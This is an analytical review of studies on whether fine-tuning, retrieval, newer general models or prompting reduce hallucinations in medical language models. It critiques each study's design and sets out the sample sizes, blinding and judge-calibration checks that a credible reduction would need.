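These are large gains over the untuned models, but a published example raises doubts about what they mean. In it, a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids came for a follow-up visit, and the input included no blood sugar reading, weight or current medication. Untuned GLM4-9B gave general advice without doses. The tuned version recommended 11 units of insulin once a day and 5 mg of a diabetes tablet, exactly what the doctor had prescribed.

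Nothing in that input supports a dose of 11 units over, say, 10 or 14. The training data may have included an earlier visit by the same patient, because the training records came from January and February 2022 and the researchers collected 300 test cases in March. The system can also retrieve information from the hospital's database of medical orders, and the published example may omit part of the input. If the dose came from an earlier visit in the training data, the test would overstate how well the model performs on new patients. A model that has learned always to give an exact dose could give a new patient a dose with no basis.

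The tuned model also left out the atorvastatin that the doctor had prescribed for the man's blood lipids. In their study, He and colleagues didn't count omissions or invented statements. They report that at least one endocrinologist judged 32 of 300 recommendations (10.7%) potentially risky, for example because the treatment was too aggressive. The study is inconsistent about whether these 300 included output from the untuned models, so we can't tell from this figure whether tuning made risky advice less common.

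*Benchmarking Large-Language Models for Resource-Efficient Medical AI for Edge Deployment*, a 2025 AAAI symposium paper by Fime, Hossain and colleagues, tested question answering without human judges. The researchers tuned Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini on five sets of medical questions and answers. They scored the output with BERTScore and with USEScore, which compares the meaning of whole sentences. Mistral had the best BERTScore on three of the five sets, though often by very little. On one set, all four models scored between 0.883 and 0.889.

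The instruction shown in the paper was to answer truthfully, but neither score measures whether the models did. Fime and colleagues give no scores for the untuned models. They write that the reference answers typically came from the training set, but elsewhere they describe a test set. If the first description is correct, the scores partly measure how well the models memorized their training answers.

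*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) says its tuned Llama 3.1 8B minimizes hallucinations in clinical summaries, but the summarization results it cites are the similarity scores ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores are almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.56. Nearly every matching word must therefore have been part of a matching pair of adjacent words, which suggests that the output repeated long passages of the reference word for word.

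Some studies score hallucination directly. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, the mean hallucination score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 after tuning.

### Finding listed facts in notes

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest reduction in counted hallucinations. The data are notes that medical students wrote about standardized patients they examined in a US licensing exam. The notes cover ten fixed cases, each with a list of features that a good note should contain, such as "no relief with asthma inhaler". The model receives a note and the list for that case, and must return the words in the note that express each feature, or nothing if the feature is absent.

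The researchers started from Mistral NeMo and compared its output with experts' annotations. On the larger of two test sets, with 20,360 features, the results were:

| Version | Hallucinated features | Missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with examples in the prompt | 3,081 (15.1%) | 6,376 (31.3%) |
| Instruction-tuned on 100 notes | 465 (2.3%) | 957 (4.7%) |
| Tuned in two phases on 700 notes | 311 (1.5%) | 708 (3.5%) |

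Hallucinated features fell by 89.9% and missing features by 88.9%, so the model didn't reduce hallucinations by extracting less. Ordinary instruction tuning on only 100 notes accounted for 94% of the drop in hallucinations.

The second phase adds two penalties to the usual loss:

L = L(SFT) + 0.2 × H + 0.5 × M

H grows when the model assigns high confidence to an extraction that doesn't match the annotations, and M grows when it misses an annotated feature. The second phase added a modest benefit. When Abumelha and colleagues trained both versions on the same 100 notes, the second phase corrected 124 features in a smaller test but introduced errors in 88 others.

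#### Why extraction is easier to check

The list sets out in advance what the model has to look for, and the correct answer for each item is either a phrase in the note or nothing. Software can search the note for each extracted phrase and check the list for anything missing.

A free-text summary has no such list. Suppose a model writes, "We changed your diabetes tablets because of your kidneys." A checker has to split this into claims, find the relevant notes and decide whether they support the stated reason. The model's wording may also be completely different from the record's.

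Abumelha and colleagues built the search into their system, which accepts an extraction only if it finds matching text in the note. They also applied this check to the untuned model, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But the check should remove most text that isn't in the note, so many of the remaining errors were probably phrases from the note matched to the wrong feature. For example, the model returned "tylenol did not help" for the feature about the asthma inhaler.

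Some other outputs counted as hallucinations were correct. One note described the same finding in two ways, "denies dyspnea" and "negative shortness of breath", but the annotators had marked only the second, so the first counted as an error.

The test was also easier than hospital work, because the training and test notes cover the same ten cases, while hospital patients are more varied. Still, the results are good evidence that tuning helps a model fill in a fixed form. A hospital that needs structured data could check the output with similar software.

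Error rates can be high even when the task is narrow. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found error rates of 23 to 25% in summaries of clot-removal reports. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and errors about which vessel the doctors had reopened accounted for another 31%. One model reported a successful procedure as unsuccessful. A form with fixed fields for side, vessel and outcome would make these errors easier to catch.

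### Counting errors in free text

In the clearest negative result, Seethakantha and colleagues found that hallucinations rose from 29 to 57 after supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. Two clinicians marked each summary separately, and disagreements were then settled.

The study also tested preference tuning, with much better results. The untuned model first wrote a summary of the hospital stay. MedCAT, a program that recognizes medical terms, flagged those in the summary that the source didn't support. The model then revised the flagged passages, and the software repeated the check until it found no more errors or reached a set limit. The researchers used the revised summary as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, then trained the model with DPO. The hallucination counts were:

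| Model | Untuned | After SFT on doctors' text | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 57 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | Not tested | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | Not tested | 13 |

Clinicians, rather than the program that guided the training, counted the errors, so this test avoids the main weakness of most work on preference tuning. However, only one clinician counted errors for the two smaller models.

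In Llama 3.1 8B, unsupported conditions fell from 8 to 3 after preference tuning, but contradictions of the source stayed at 8. MedCAT may be poor at detecting contradictions, since a summary can contradict the record while using only terms that appear in it. Clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model probably didn't reduce its errors by leaving out important content, though the study did not count omissions.

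The test was small, as the average ratings are all multiples of 1/40, which suggests that two clinicians rated 20 summaries from each version. If errors were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 29 to 57 about once in 300 tests, and one as large as 29 to 15 about once in 20. But errors tend to cluster in certain summaries, so chance would produce such gaps more often than this. The drop from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B could easily be chance. That model had the fewest hallucinations before tuning, so it had the least room to improve.

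### The studies compared

Three of the eight studies in the table counted hallucinations, but only two, Abumelha et al. and Seethakantha et al., compared the counts with those of the untuned model.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Measure | Result | Hallucinations counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions* | Discharge instructions | Two tuned versions with different prompts | Overlap scores; safety ratings by two physicians | BERTScore 78.9 and 87.1; 34 and 2 of 40 outputs unsafe | No |
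| Burn and colleagues | Discharge notes in German | Tuned, prompted and larger models | Overlap scores; ratings by nine physicians | Median 33 tuned, 32 with four examples, 28 with instructions only | No, rated from 1 to 5 |
| Ahmed and Sadeque | Notes from conversations | Four tuned models | Overlap scores; ratings by one physician | Medical accuracy 4.29 to 4.66 out of 5 | No |
| He and colleagues | Diabetes treatment advice | Three models before and after tuning | Overlap scores; ratings by five physicians | Medication accuracy up from 2.80–2.98 to 4.26–4.68 out of 5 | No |
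| Fime and colleagues | Medical questions | Four tuned models | Similarity scores only | Mistral 7B best on three of five sets by BERTScore | No |
| *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* | Summaries of clot-removal reports | Tuned models | Hallucination rate | 23 to 25% | Yes |
| Abumelha and colleagues | Finding listed facts in notes | Before and after tuning | Match with expert annotations | 3,081 hallucinated features before, 311 after | Yes |
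| Seethakantha and colleagues | Summaries for patients | Before and after tuning | Blind count by clinicians | 29 before, 57 after SFT, 15 after preference tuning | Yes |

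## Do stronger general models, retrieval or prompting work better?

For answering medical questions, retrieval has worked about as well as instruction tuning, or better, and combining the two scored best in the one study that rated hallucination directly. For writing from a patient's record, switching to a newer general model may help as much as tuning an older one. Prompts that make a model reason step by step or check its own answer often help too, but showing it examples of hallucinations does little by itself.

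### Medical models against general ones

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* tested seven general-purpose models and four medical models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed general model from the same company, scored 87.6%.

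The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 19 to 31 points. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. The reported effect size implies 23 of 28, so one of the two reported figures is probably wrong, but the medical models did worse in most pairings under both.

The study concludes that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that models acquire in large-scale pretraining, not from narrow medical training. The comparison can't show this, because the two groups also differ in size and generation. The gap between them combines two quantities:

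observed gap = how far the medical models' starting models lagged − how much medical training helped

The 25-point gap between the medical and general models fits equally well with medical training having helped or hurt. If training improved every medical model by 10 points, their starting models were 35 points behind the general group. If it made every medical model 10 points worse, the starting models were 15 points behind.

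#### Comparing a model with its own starting model

MedGemma allows a cleaner comparison, because Google built it on Gemma 3, a general open-weight model that anyone can test beside it. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, gives both models' accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 50.7% | 64.4% |
| 27 billion parameters | 74.9% | 87.7% |

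Medical training raised accuracy by about 13 points at both model sizes, but the large general model still beat the small medical one by 10.5 points. Someone who compared only those two models might wrongly conclude that medical training lowers accuracy.

Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, report that MedGemma also outperformed Gemma 3 beyond exam questions, on tasks kept out of its training. It improved by 2.6 to 10% in answering questions about medical images, 15.5 to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-rays, and 10.8% in tests where the model has to act in several steps. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that further tuning on a narrower field, such as chest X-ray reporting or retrieving information from health records, improves MedGemma again.

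An improvement on MedQA is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge has become more accessible, but weak evidence that it will invent fewer statements in free text. Every wrong choice on the exam is a false answer, and at the larger size these fell from 25.1% to 12.3%. But the model only picks from a list of answers, so it cannot invent a drug or a dose. Both models' training data may also have included some of the questions, because exam questions have circulated online for years.

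Medical training has produced worse results on clinical notes. The occupational therapy model and the Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on doctors' summaries both performed worse than their starting models.

#### Switching to a newer general model

The count by Seethakantha and colleagues also suggests that a hospital could benefit from changing models. Gemma 3 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B but about eight months newer, and without any tuning it hallucinated no more than Llama did after preference tuning. The comparison is rough because only one clinician checked Gemma's summaries. Downloading a different model takes much less work than building thousands of training pairs.

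A large enough general model can also hallucinate less than a tuned one. In the experiment with cleaned training text, GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt produced less than a third as many hallucinations as the better of the two tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. Hospitals that had to keep their data on site couldn't have used GPT-4 because it was a closed model, but current open-weight models are much stronger than Llama 2.

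When a newer model comes out, a hospital that has tuned an older one has to decide whether to repeat the tuning or keep the older model, whose advantage may have disappeared.

### MedGemma 2

The effects of medical training are hard to separate from general progress in language models. The smaller version of MedGemma 2, Google's newest medical model, answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Some of that 13-point gain may come simply from building on Gemma 4 instead of Gemma 3. The predecessor's score is also higher than the 64.4% in the table above, so Google may have tested a different version or used different settings.

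Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, compares the larger MedGemma 2 with its starting model, Gemma 4 26B. On MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can use medical software tools, MedGemma 2 scores 86.3% and Gemma 4 26B scores 81.3%, so medical training removed about a quarter of the failures. The figures come from Google's own tests. Yesil (2026), in *MedGemma 2 Brings Tool-Use to Health AI*, reports that the model also outperforms its starting model on AgentEHR and MedCalc-Bench, which test work with health records and clinical calculations.

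These scores don't measure how often the model invents statements. MedGemma 2 no longer has to answer from memory, which may be a more relevant change. It can query a database for a patient's history, write code to calculate a risk score, and cite passages from PubMed or a hospital's own guidelines, which gives doctors something they can check instead of a guess.

Tools also introduce new errors. Yesil warns that a wrong query or a miscalculated score can do more harm than a poor summary. For example, a query that searches the wrong field for allergies would return nothing, and the model might then write that the patient has no allergies. A checker that compared this statement only with the query's result would accept it, because the two agree.

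The larger model is meant for servers and has 25.2 billion parameters, but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. The smaller model also comes in a compressed version of 4 to 5 GB that runs on a phone, which could suit hospitals and clinics with little computing power. Faisal points out that Google has published no accuracy scores for this version, so developers will have to test it themselves.

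### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation turns a question that the model would answer from memory into one that it can answer from a text. The system that Mayo Clinic researchers built for *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* is a typical example. They collected about 360 pages of advice for patients recovering from surgery. Their software cut the pages into overlapping passages of up to 2,048 tokens and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a patient asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by a relevance score:

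score = 0.4 × similarity in meaning + 0.6 × overlap in words

It then places the 20 best passages in the prompt, together with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Suppose a patient asks how much drain output is normal. A general passage about wound care might score 0.9 for meaning but only 0.2 for shared words, for a combined score of 0.48. A passage that uses the words "drain output" might score 0.6 for meaning and 0.7 for shared words, for a combined score of 0.66, so it would rank higher. The researchers gave shared words more weight because the exact term often matters in medicine. When they gave more weight to meaning, the software sometimes returned less precise passages on the right topic.

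The software occasionally missed the relevant instructions when it retrieved 10 passages, and retrieving 30 sometimes put repeated or conflicting advice in the prompt.

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so it avoids the hallucinations that can follow from training on new facts. A hospital can also update the system by replacing a document when a guideline changes. The model can still ignore the retrieved passage, misread it, or answer from its training when no passage contains the answer.

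### The Mayo Clinic comparison

The Mayo Clinic researchers compared four set-ups of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One received only the patient's question. The second had been tuned on 450 questions with expert answers, the third used retrieval, and the fourth used both. Three clinicians judged whether each of 150 answers was correct, without knowing which set-up had written it. An LLM judge and one clinician also scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe):

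| Measure | Question only | Tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, LLM judge | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hallucination score, clinician | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers to 120 postoperative questions | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Unrelated questions declined, out of 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

Tuning and retrieval did equally well, though a test of this size could miss a difference. Hallucination scores didn't differ to a statistically significant degree among the three improved set-ups (tuning, retrieval and both combined). On postoperative questions, only the combination was significantly more accurate than the model given the question alone, with 4 wrong answers compared with 18.

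The judge's and the clinician's average scores never differed by more than 0.1. This agreement supports ranking the untuned model below the others. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because two raters can reach the same average while objecting to different statements.

#### What the untuned model was missing

The large drop from 2.3 partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. They gave the untuned model no instructions, but gave each of the other three a prompt describing how to behave, including when to decline. Thirty of the 150 questions had nothing to do with surgery. The untuned model answered all thirty, which is reasonable for a general assistant without instructions to decline, but the study counted these answers as failures.

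These 30 answers could account for most of the difference in hallucination scores. If each received the worst score of 5, the untuned model's average on the other 120 questions would be:

(150 × 2.3 − 30 × 5) / 120 ≈ 1.6

If each of the tuned model's 30 refusals gets a perfect score of 1, the same calculation gives about 1.4. The true gap on postoperative questions is probably between this small difference and the published one. Adding one sentence to the untuned model's prompt might have closed much of that gap.

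The untuned model was also at a disadvantage because its answers were about five times as long as the tuned model's. The raters scored hallucination against a reference answer, and a longer answer contains more statements that the reference lacks, including true ones. The reference answers, training answers and retrieval documents also came from the same source materials, which favored the three set-ups that had access to those materials.

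The shorter answers weren't less complete, however. Clinicians rated completeness at 4.5 out of 5 for both the tuned and retrieval set-ups and 3.9 for the untuned one, so the improvement didn't come simply from leaving out information.

Another problem is that 50 of the 150 test questions, covering emergencies and unrelated topics, appeared word for word in the validation set. The researchers used that set to choose the version of the tuned model and adjust the retrieval settings. The other 100 were new, and the researchers found no exact duplicates of them in the training set.

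Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a closed model, which a hospital can tune only through Google's service. The results may not carry over to a small open-weight model. Twenty passages of up to 2,048 tokens can add about 41,000 tokens to a prompt, and small models tend to handle long inputs less well. Routine advice on wounds and pain relief is probably already familiar to a model of Gemini's size, which could explain why 20 passes through the training answers did no visible harm.

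### Retrieval and tuning on a small open model

Japan had only 389 certified genetic counselors in December 2023. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models for Genetic Counseling Support*, Fukushima, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small model could help answer questions about inherited disease. They chose calm2-7b-chat, an open-weight Japanese model with 7 billion parameters, because a model that runs offline can keep genetic data and family histories private.

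The researchers collected 899 questions with expert answers and used them both as training examples for LoRA and as documents for retrieval. The study is therefore a fairly direct test of whether training a model on a text works better than letting it look the text up. The researchers also tried a prompt with guidelines on safety and content.

Two genetic counselors and an ophthalmologist, all members of the research team, rated the answers to 120 questions from the public. They judged whether an answer contained inappropriate information, whether it was sufficient, how much harm it could do, and whether it agreed with medical consensus. Retrieval improved all four ratings. Instruction tuning and the longer prompt did less well.

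The tuning was very light, though. The model saw each example once, in batches of 64, so training took only about 14 updates. Only 208 of the 899 examples concerned genetic counseling. The rest came from a general health site run by the broadcaster NHK, with advice on matters such as drinking with gout. A retrieval system can leave out the gout advice when someone asks about an inherited eye disease, but tuning adjusts the model toward every answer in the set. The result is good evidence that retrieval makes better use of a small, mixed collection, but it doesn't show that retrieval would beat thorough tuning on a large one.

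Lin and colleagues found a similar result with biographies. Llama 2 7B wrote more accurate biographies when it was given retrieved passages, but training it on those biographies did not make it more accurate.

Some of the counseling model's errors had little to do with missing documents. It promoted prenatal testing inappropriately and criticized relatives, and retrieving facts won't correct these failures of judgment. It also stated wrong probabilities. One person in the test set had a father and an uncle with Crohn's disease and asked about the chance of developing it. If none of the retrieved passages gives that figure, a model may still make one up to answer the question.

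### Prompting

The simplest change to a prompt is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, this significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so the share containing hallucinations fell by at least three quarters without additional training.

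That is a larger improvement than most tuning studies report, but Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons well. A small model can also write plausible steps that lead to the wrong answer. The researchers argue that the written steps let a model check its own work for errors, which should work only if the model can recognize them.

#### Showing a model its mistakes

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompting methods on smaller open-weight models, using 962 questions about discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, such as which drugs a patient went home with. The researchers first ran BioMistral-7B, a medical model they chose because it hallucinates often. It got 348 questions wrong when they used GPT-4o to check its answers against the reference answers.

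The researchers collected those wrong answers and their corrections into a library of examples. For each new question, the software could find a similar case and show it to the model before the model answered. The researchers tried correct examples, wrong examples with corrections, and pairs with one of each, and found that examples alone helped little.

They had more success with a method they call self-critique:

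1. The model answers the question.
2. The same model looks for the most significant error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it does find an error, the software retrieves the mistake from the library whose discharge summary is most similar, and the model writes a new answer.
4. The model compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one seems to contain more errors.

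Self-critique significantly improved accuracy in three of five models from the BioMistral, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. All five ran on a single high-end gaming graphics card. The method is slower for flagged questions, which need four rounds of generation instead of one.

An invented example shows why the method may help one model and not another. Suppose a model gets 64 of 100 answers right. It flags 18 of its 36 wrong answers and corrects 7 of them, but it also flags 6 right answers and makes 3 of them wrong. It ends with 68 right. Another model with the same starting score might also correct 7 answers but flag 20 right ones and make 10 of them wrong, which would leave it with 61. The final comparison should prevent some of this damage, but the model that made the mistake also makes the comparison.

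The study also counts omissions and vague answers as errors, so its results are less specific to hallucination than its name suggests. In one example, the model listed two of a patient's four discharge drugs, and in another it called the potassium level "low" without giving the number. Neither answer contains an invented fact. An increase in accuracy could therefore come from more complete answers as well as fewer false statements.

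GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgments were difficult to check against human ones. Three medical students labeled the same 100 answers, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.29 out of 1. The researchers attribute this mainly to one first-year student who graded more strictly than the others. They also designed the method on one of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, so the result for that model may somewhat favor the method.

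#### Examples of good notes

Examples can be more useful when they show a model what to write. In the test at the Swiss hospital in Aarau, adding four example notes to the prompt raised physicians' ratings by most of the amount that tuning did. A hospital should first check such examples for unsupported details, because the model may imitate those too. There were hints of this in GPT-4's results with uncleaned summaries.

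### Matching the method to the error

These methods correct different faults, so the better choice depends on why a model makes its mistakes:

| Cause of the error | Example | Methods most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The dose of a rarely used drug | Retrieval |
| The model has the facts but combines them wrongly | Reporting a suspected diagnosis as confirmed | A stronger general model, step-by-step reasoning, self-critique |
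| The model doesn't know what the hospital wants | Answering a question it should pass to a doctor | Clear instructions, then tuning if they aren't enough |
| Training taught the model to add unsupported details | A metformin dose that isn't in the record | Cleaner training text, preference tuning, or the untuned model |

In strong models, faulty reasoning may be a bigger problem than missing knowledge. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, physicians reviewed the remaining errors and attributed 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. Neither retrieving a guideline nor training on more medical facts would correct a model that confuses a drug's side effect with the illness the drug treats.

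*Med-HEAL* also shows that supplying a source does not prevent all errors. BioMistral always had the patient's discharge summaries in its prompt, but it answered 74.1% of questions correctly when there was one summary, 62.3% when there were two and 38.9% when there were three. Questions that span several hospital stays may be harder, but the researchers also saw the model confuse one admission with another. GPT-4o labeled 82.2% of the wrong answers as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as citing fabricated sources. For a long record, a hospital would therefore need retrieval that selects the right notes and a model that does not confuse them.

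Small open-weight models probably have more gaps in their knowledge, so retrieval helps them more with medical questions. Retrieval also suits facts that change. Liao and colleagues point out that new drug approvals and revised guidelines can make a tuned model outdated.

Tuning is better suited to stable behavior, such as filling in a fixed form or declining questions outside a service's scope. Even for this behavior, the Mayo Clinic results don't show how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the accompanying instructions. A hospital could check this before paying for tuning by giving a current untuned model the same instructions and documents, then counting its errors on the same patients.

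## What must a study show before a reported reduction is believed?

A study has to show that the tuning caused the reduction, that the drop is too large to be chance, and that the model didn't achieve it by writing less. This design covers the main ways a comparison can go wrong:

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same starting model, prompt and decoding settings before and after tuning | Crediting tuning with the effect of a better prompt or a newer model |
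| Test patients absent from training and from the choice of model version | Mistaking memorized records for accuracy |
| Omissions, refusals and length reported beside hallucinations | Scoring a model higher for saying less |
| Blinded judges, with any LLM judge checked on the tuned model's own output | Mistaking a change of style for a change in accuracy |
| Enough documents, with the analysis done by document | Mistaking chance for an effect |
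| Errors graded by severity | Treating an invented dose like an invented adjective |
| Several runs and several wordings of the prompt | Relying on one lucky output or one lucky prompt |
| Tests at another hospital and after release | Assuming that the result holds for other records and later dates |

### Change only the training

Researchers should run the tuned model and its starting model with the same prompt, chat template, source documents and decoding settings (which control how randomly a model picks words and how long its output can be). The study of discharge instructions never tested its starting model, so it couldn't measure the effect of tuning.

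Asgari and colleagues had a good rule for testing prompts, which was to change one thing at a time and compare the result with a fixed baseline on the same transcripts. They also fixed GPT-4's random seed and set its temperature to zero. But the two prompts behind their reported 75% drop in major hallucinations differ in the opening instructions, the layout of the note and the style rules, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

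Using the same prompt for the original and tuned models favors the tuned model if it was trained on that prompt thousands of times. A second comparison should give the original model the best prompt the researchers can write, including instructions for handling missing information and a few example notes without unsupported details. This comparison shows whether a hospital needs the training, while the same-prompt comparison isolates the training's effect.

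A software bug can also spoil the comparison. Tran and Dang, whose worst bug was a wrong chat template, recommend comparing the exact tokens each program produces for the same record, including where the answer begins and where it cuts off long text. Researchers should also repeat the tuning with different random seeds, since a single run may go unusually well or badly.

### Keep the test patients out of training

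A study should show that it kept all of a patient's documents in the same set, either training or test. If the data is split by document instead, a patient with five admissions could have four discharge summaries in the training set and the fifth in the test set. The tuned model might then write the correct metformin dose because it learned it in training, even though the test record doesn't contain it, and a judge who compared the output with the doctor's summary would count the dose as correct.

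Ideally, the test records should also be newer than the training records. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state the dates of the oldest and newest text used in training and testing, which lets readers check for overlap.

Developers need a third group of patients for choosing settings and deciding which saved version of the model to keep. In the Mayo Clinic study, one third of the test questions were also in the set used for those choices. Making these choices on the test set can produce an apparent improvement where there is none. Suppose ten saved versions all hallucinate in 4% of statements, and researchers test each on 1,000 statements. Each measured rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. If the ten results vary independently, the lowest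 will be about 3.0% on average, which looks like a reduction of a quarter.

Public test sets may also have been in the starting model's pretraining data. Recent records from a hospital's own archive avoid this risk.

### Report omissions, refusals and length

A study should report the number of unsupported statements per summary, the percentage of statements that are unsupported, and the average summary length, because a model can lower the first figure just by writing less. Suppose an untuned model writes 40 statements per summary and 4% are unsupported, which is 1.6 per summary. If the tuned model writes only 20 statements and 4% are still unsupported, the count halves to 0.8 even though the percentage hasn't changed.

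A study needs to define in advance which omissions count as errors, because every summary has to leave something out. Before seeing any output, clinicians can list the facts that a safe summary of each test record must contain. They can then count how many of those facts each version misses.

For medical questions, the results should show right answers, wrong answers and refusals as shares of all questions. If a tuned model refuses 50 of 100 questions, gets 40 right and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions but 20% of those it answered. An untuned model that answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong has an error rate of 20% either way, but it gives twice as many right answers.

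### Blind the judges and check the automatic ones

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* asks for at least two independent experts per text, a random reading order, blinding and a measure of how well the experts agree. Experts may still recognize a model after its name is removed, as the heading marks in the discharge-instruction study showed. Researchers should remove such marks and ask the experts afterward to guess which version wrote each text. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

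An LLM judge needs its own test, on output from both versions. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated statements that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound statements that it passes. If clinicians have measured both, a standard formula corrects the judge's count:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works only if it uses the judge's accuracy on each version. Suppose the judge raises fewer false alarms after tuning, while the true rate stays at 4%:

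| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Rate the judge measures | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with the judge's accuracy on the same version | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Corrected with its accuracy on the untuned version | 4.0% | 1.7% |

Researchers who checked the judge only on the untuned model would report that hallucinations had fallen by more than half. To measure both figures, clinicians have to label a random sample of the statements the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

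### Count enough documents

The number of statements needed depends on the size of the change. For a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each version needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. For a fall from 4% to 2%, this gives:

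7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140 statements per version

The formula assumes that statements are independent, but statements in one document aren't. A confusing record can lead to several errors in the same summary, so 20 statements from one summary carry less information than 20 from different summaries. The usual correction multiplies n by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of statements per document and r measures how strongly errors cluster within documents, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 20 statements per document and r at 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Even weak clustering therefore nearly doubles the sample:

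| r | Multiplier | Statements per version | Documents per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,140 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,220 | 112 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 3,310 | 166 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 5,470 | 274 |

A study needs fewer records if both versions of the model summarize the same ones and the analysis compares the summaries record by record. But 20 records are still very few. In the experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues, which used 20, the 95% interval around a 40% reduction included zero.

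A study needs a larger sample to detect a reduction in rarer errors. Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 3,200 sentences per version before any correction for clustering, and detecting a halving of major hallucinations alone would take about 7,200. Each of their set-ups produced 25 notes, or roughly 720 sentences.

The reported 75% drop in major hallucinations was a fall from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would split five errors at least this unevenly about three times in eight. The same sample was large enough to reveal serious harm when the software first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. If errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 tests.

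#### What zero errors can show

A model that sometimes hallucinates can still produce a sample with no hallucinations. If a share p of its outputs contains a hallucination, the chance of seeing none in 100 outputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 clean outputs are still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. For any large sample without hallucinations, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contains a dangerous error, a hospital would therefore need about 3,000 summaries without one.

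Asgari and colleagues report that changes to one set of prompts reduced major omissions from 61 to none. The improvement is real, but the sample was only 25 notes, so up to 11% of notes could still contain a major omission.

### Grade errors by severity

The total number of errors can fall while dangerous ones become more common. The framework that Asgari and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 therefore grades each error as major or minor. In the 450 notes they examined, hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often major (44% against 17%).

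The framework also sorts hallucinations by type. Fabrications made up 43%, and about 30% were negations, in which the note denies something established in the conversation. Most of the rest mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% of the total stated a cause nobody had given. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying, because a reader who finds two conflicting statements in a note can't tell which is true without the conversation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which sets out next steps for colleagues.

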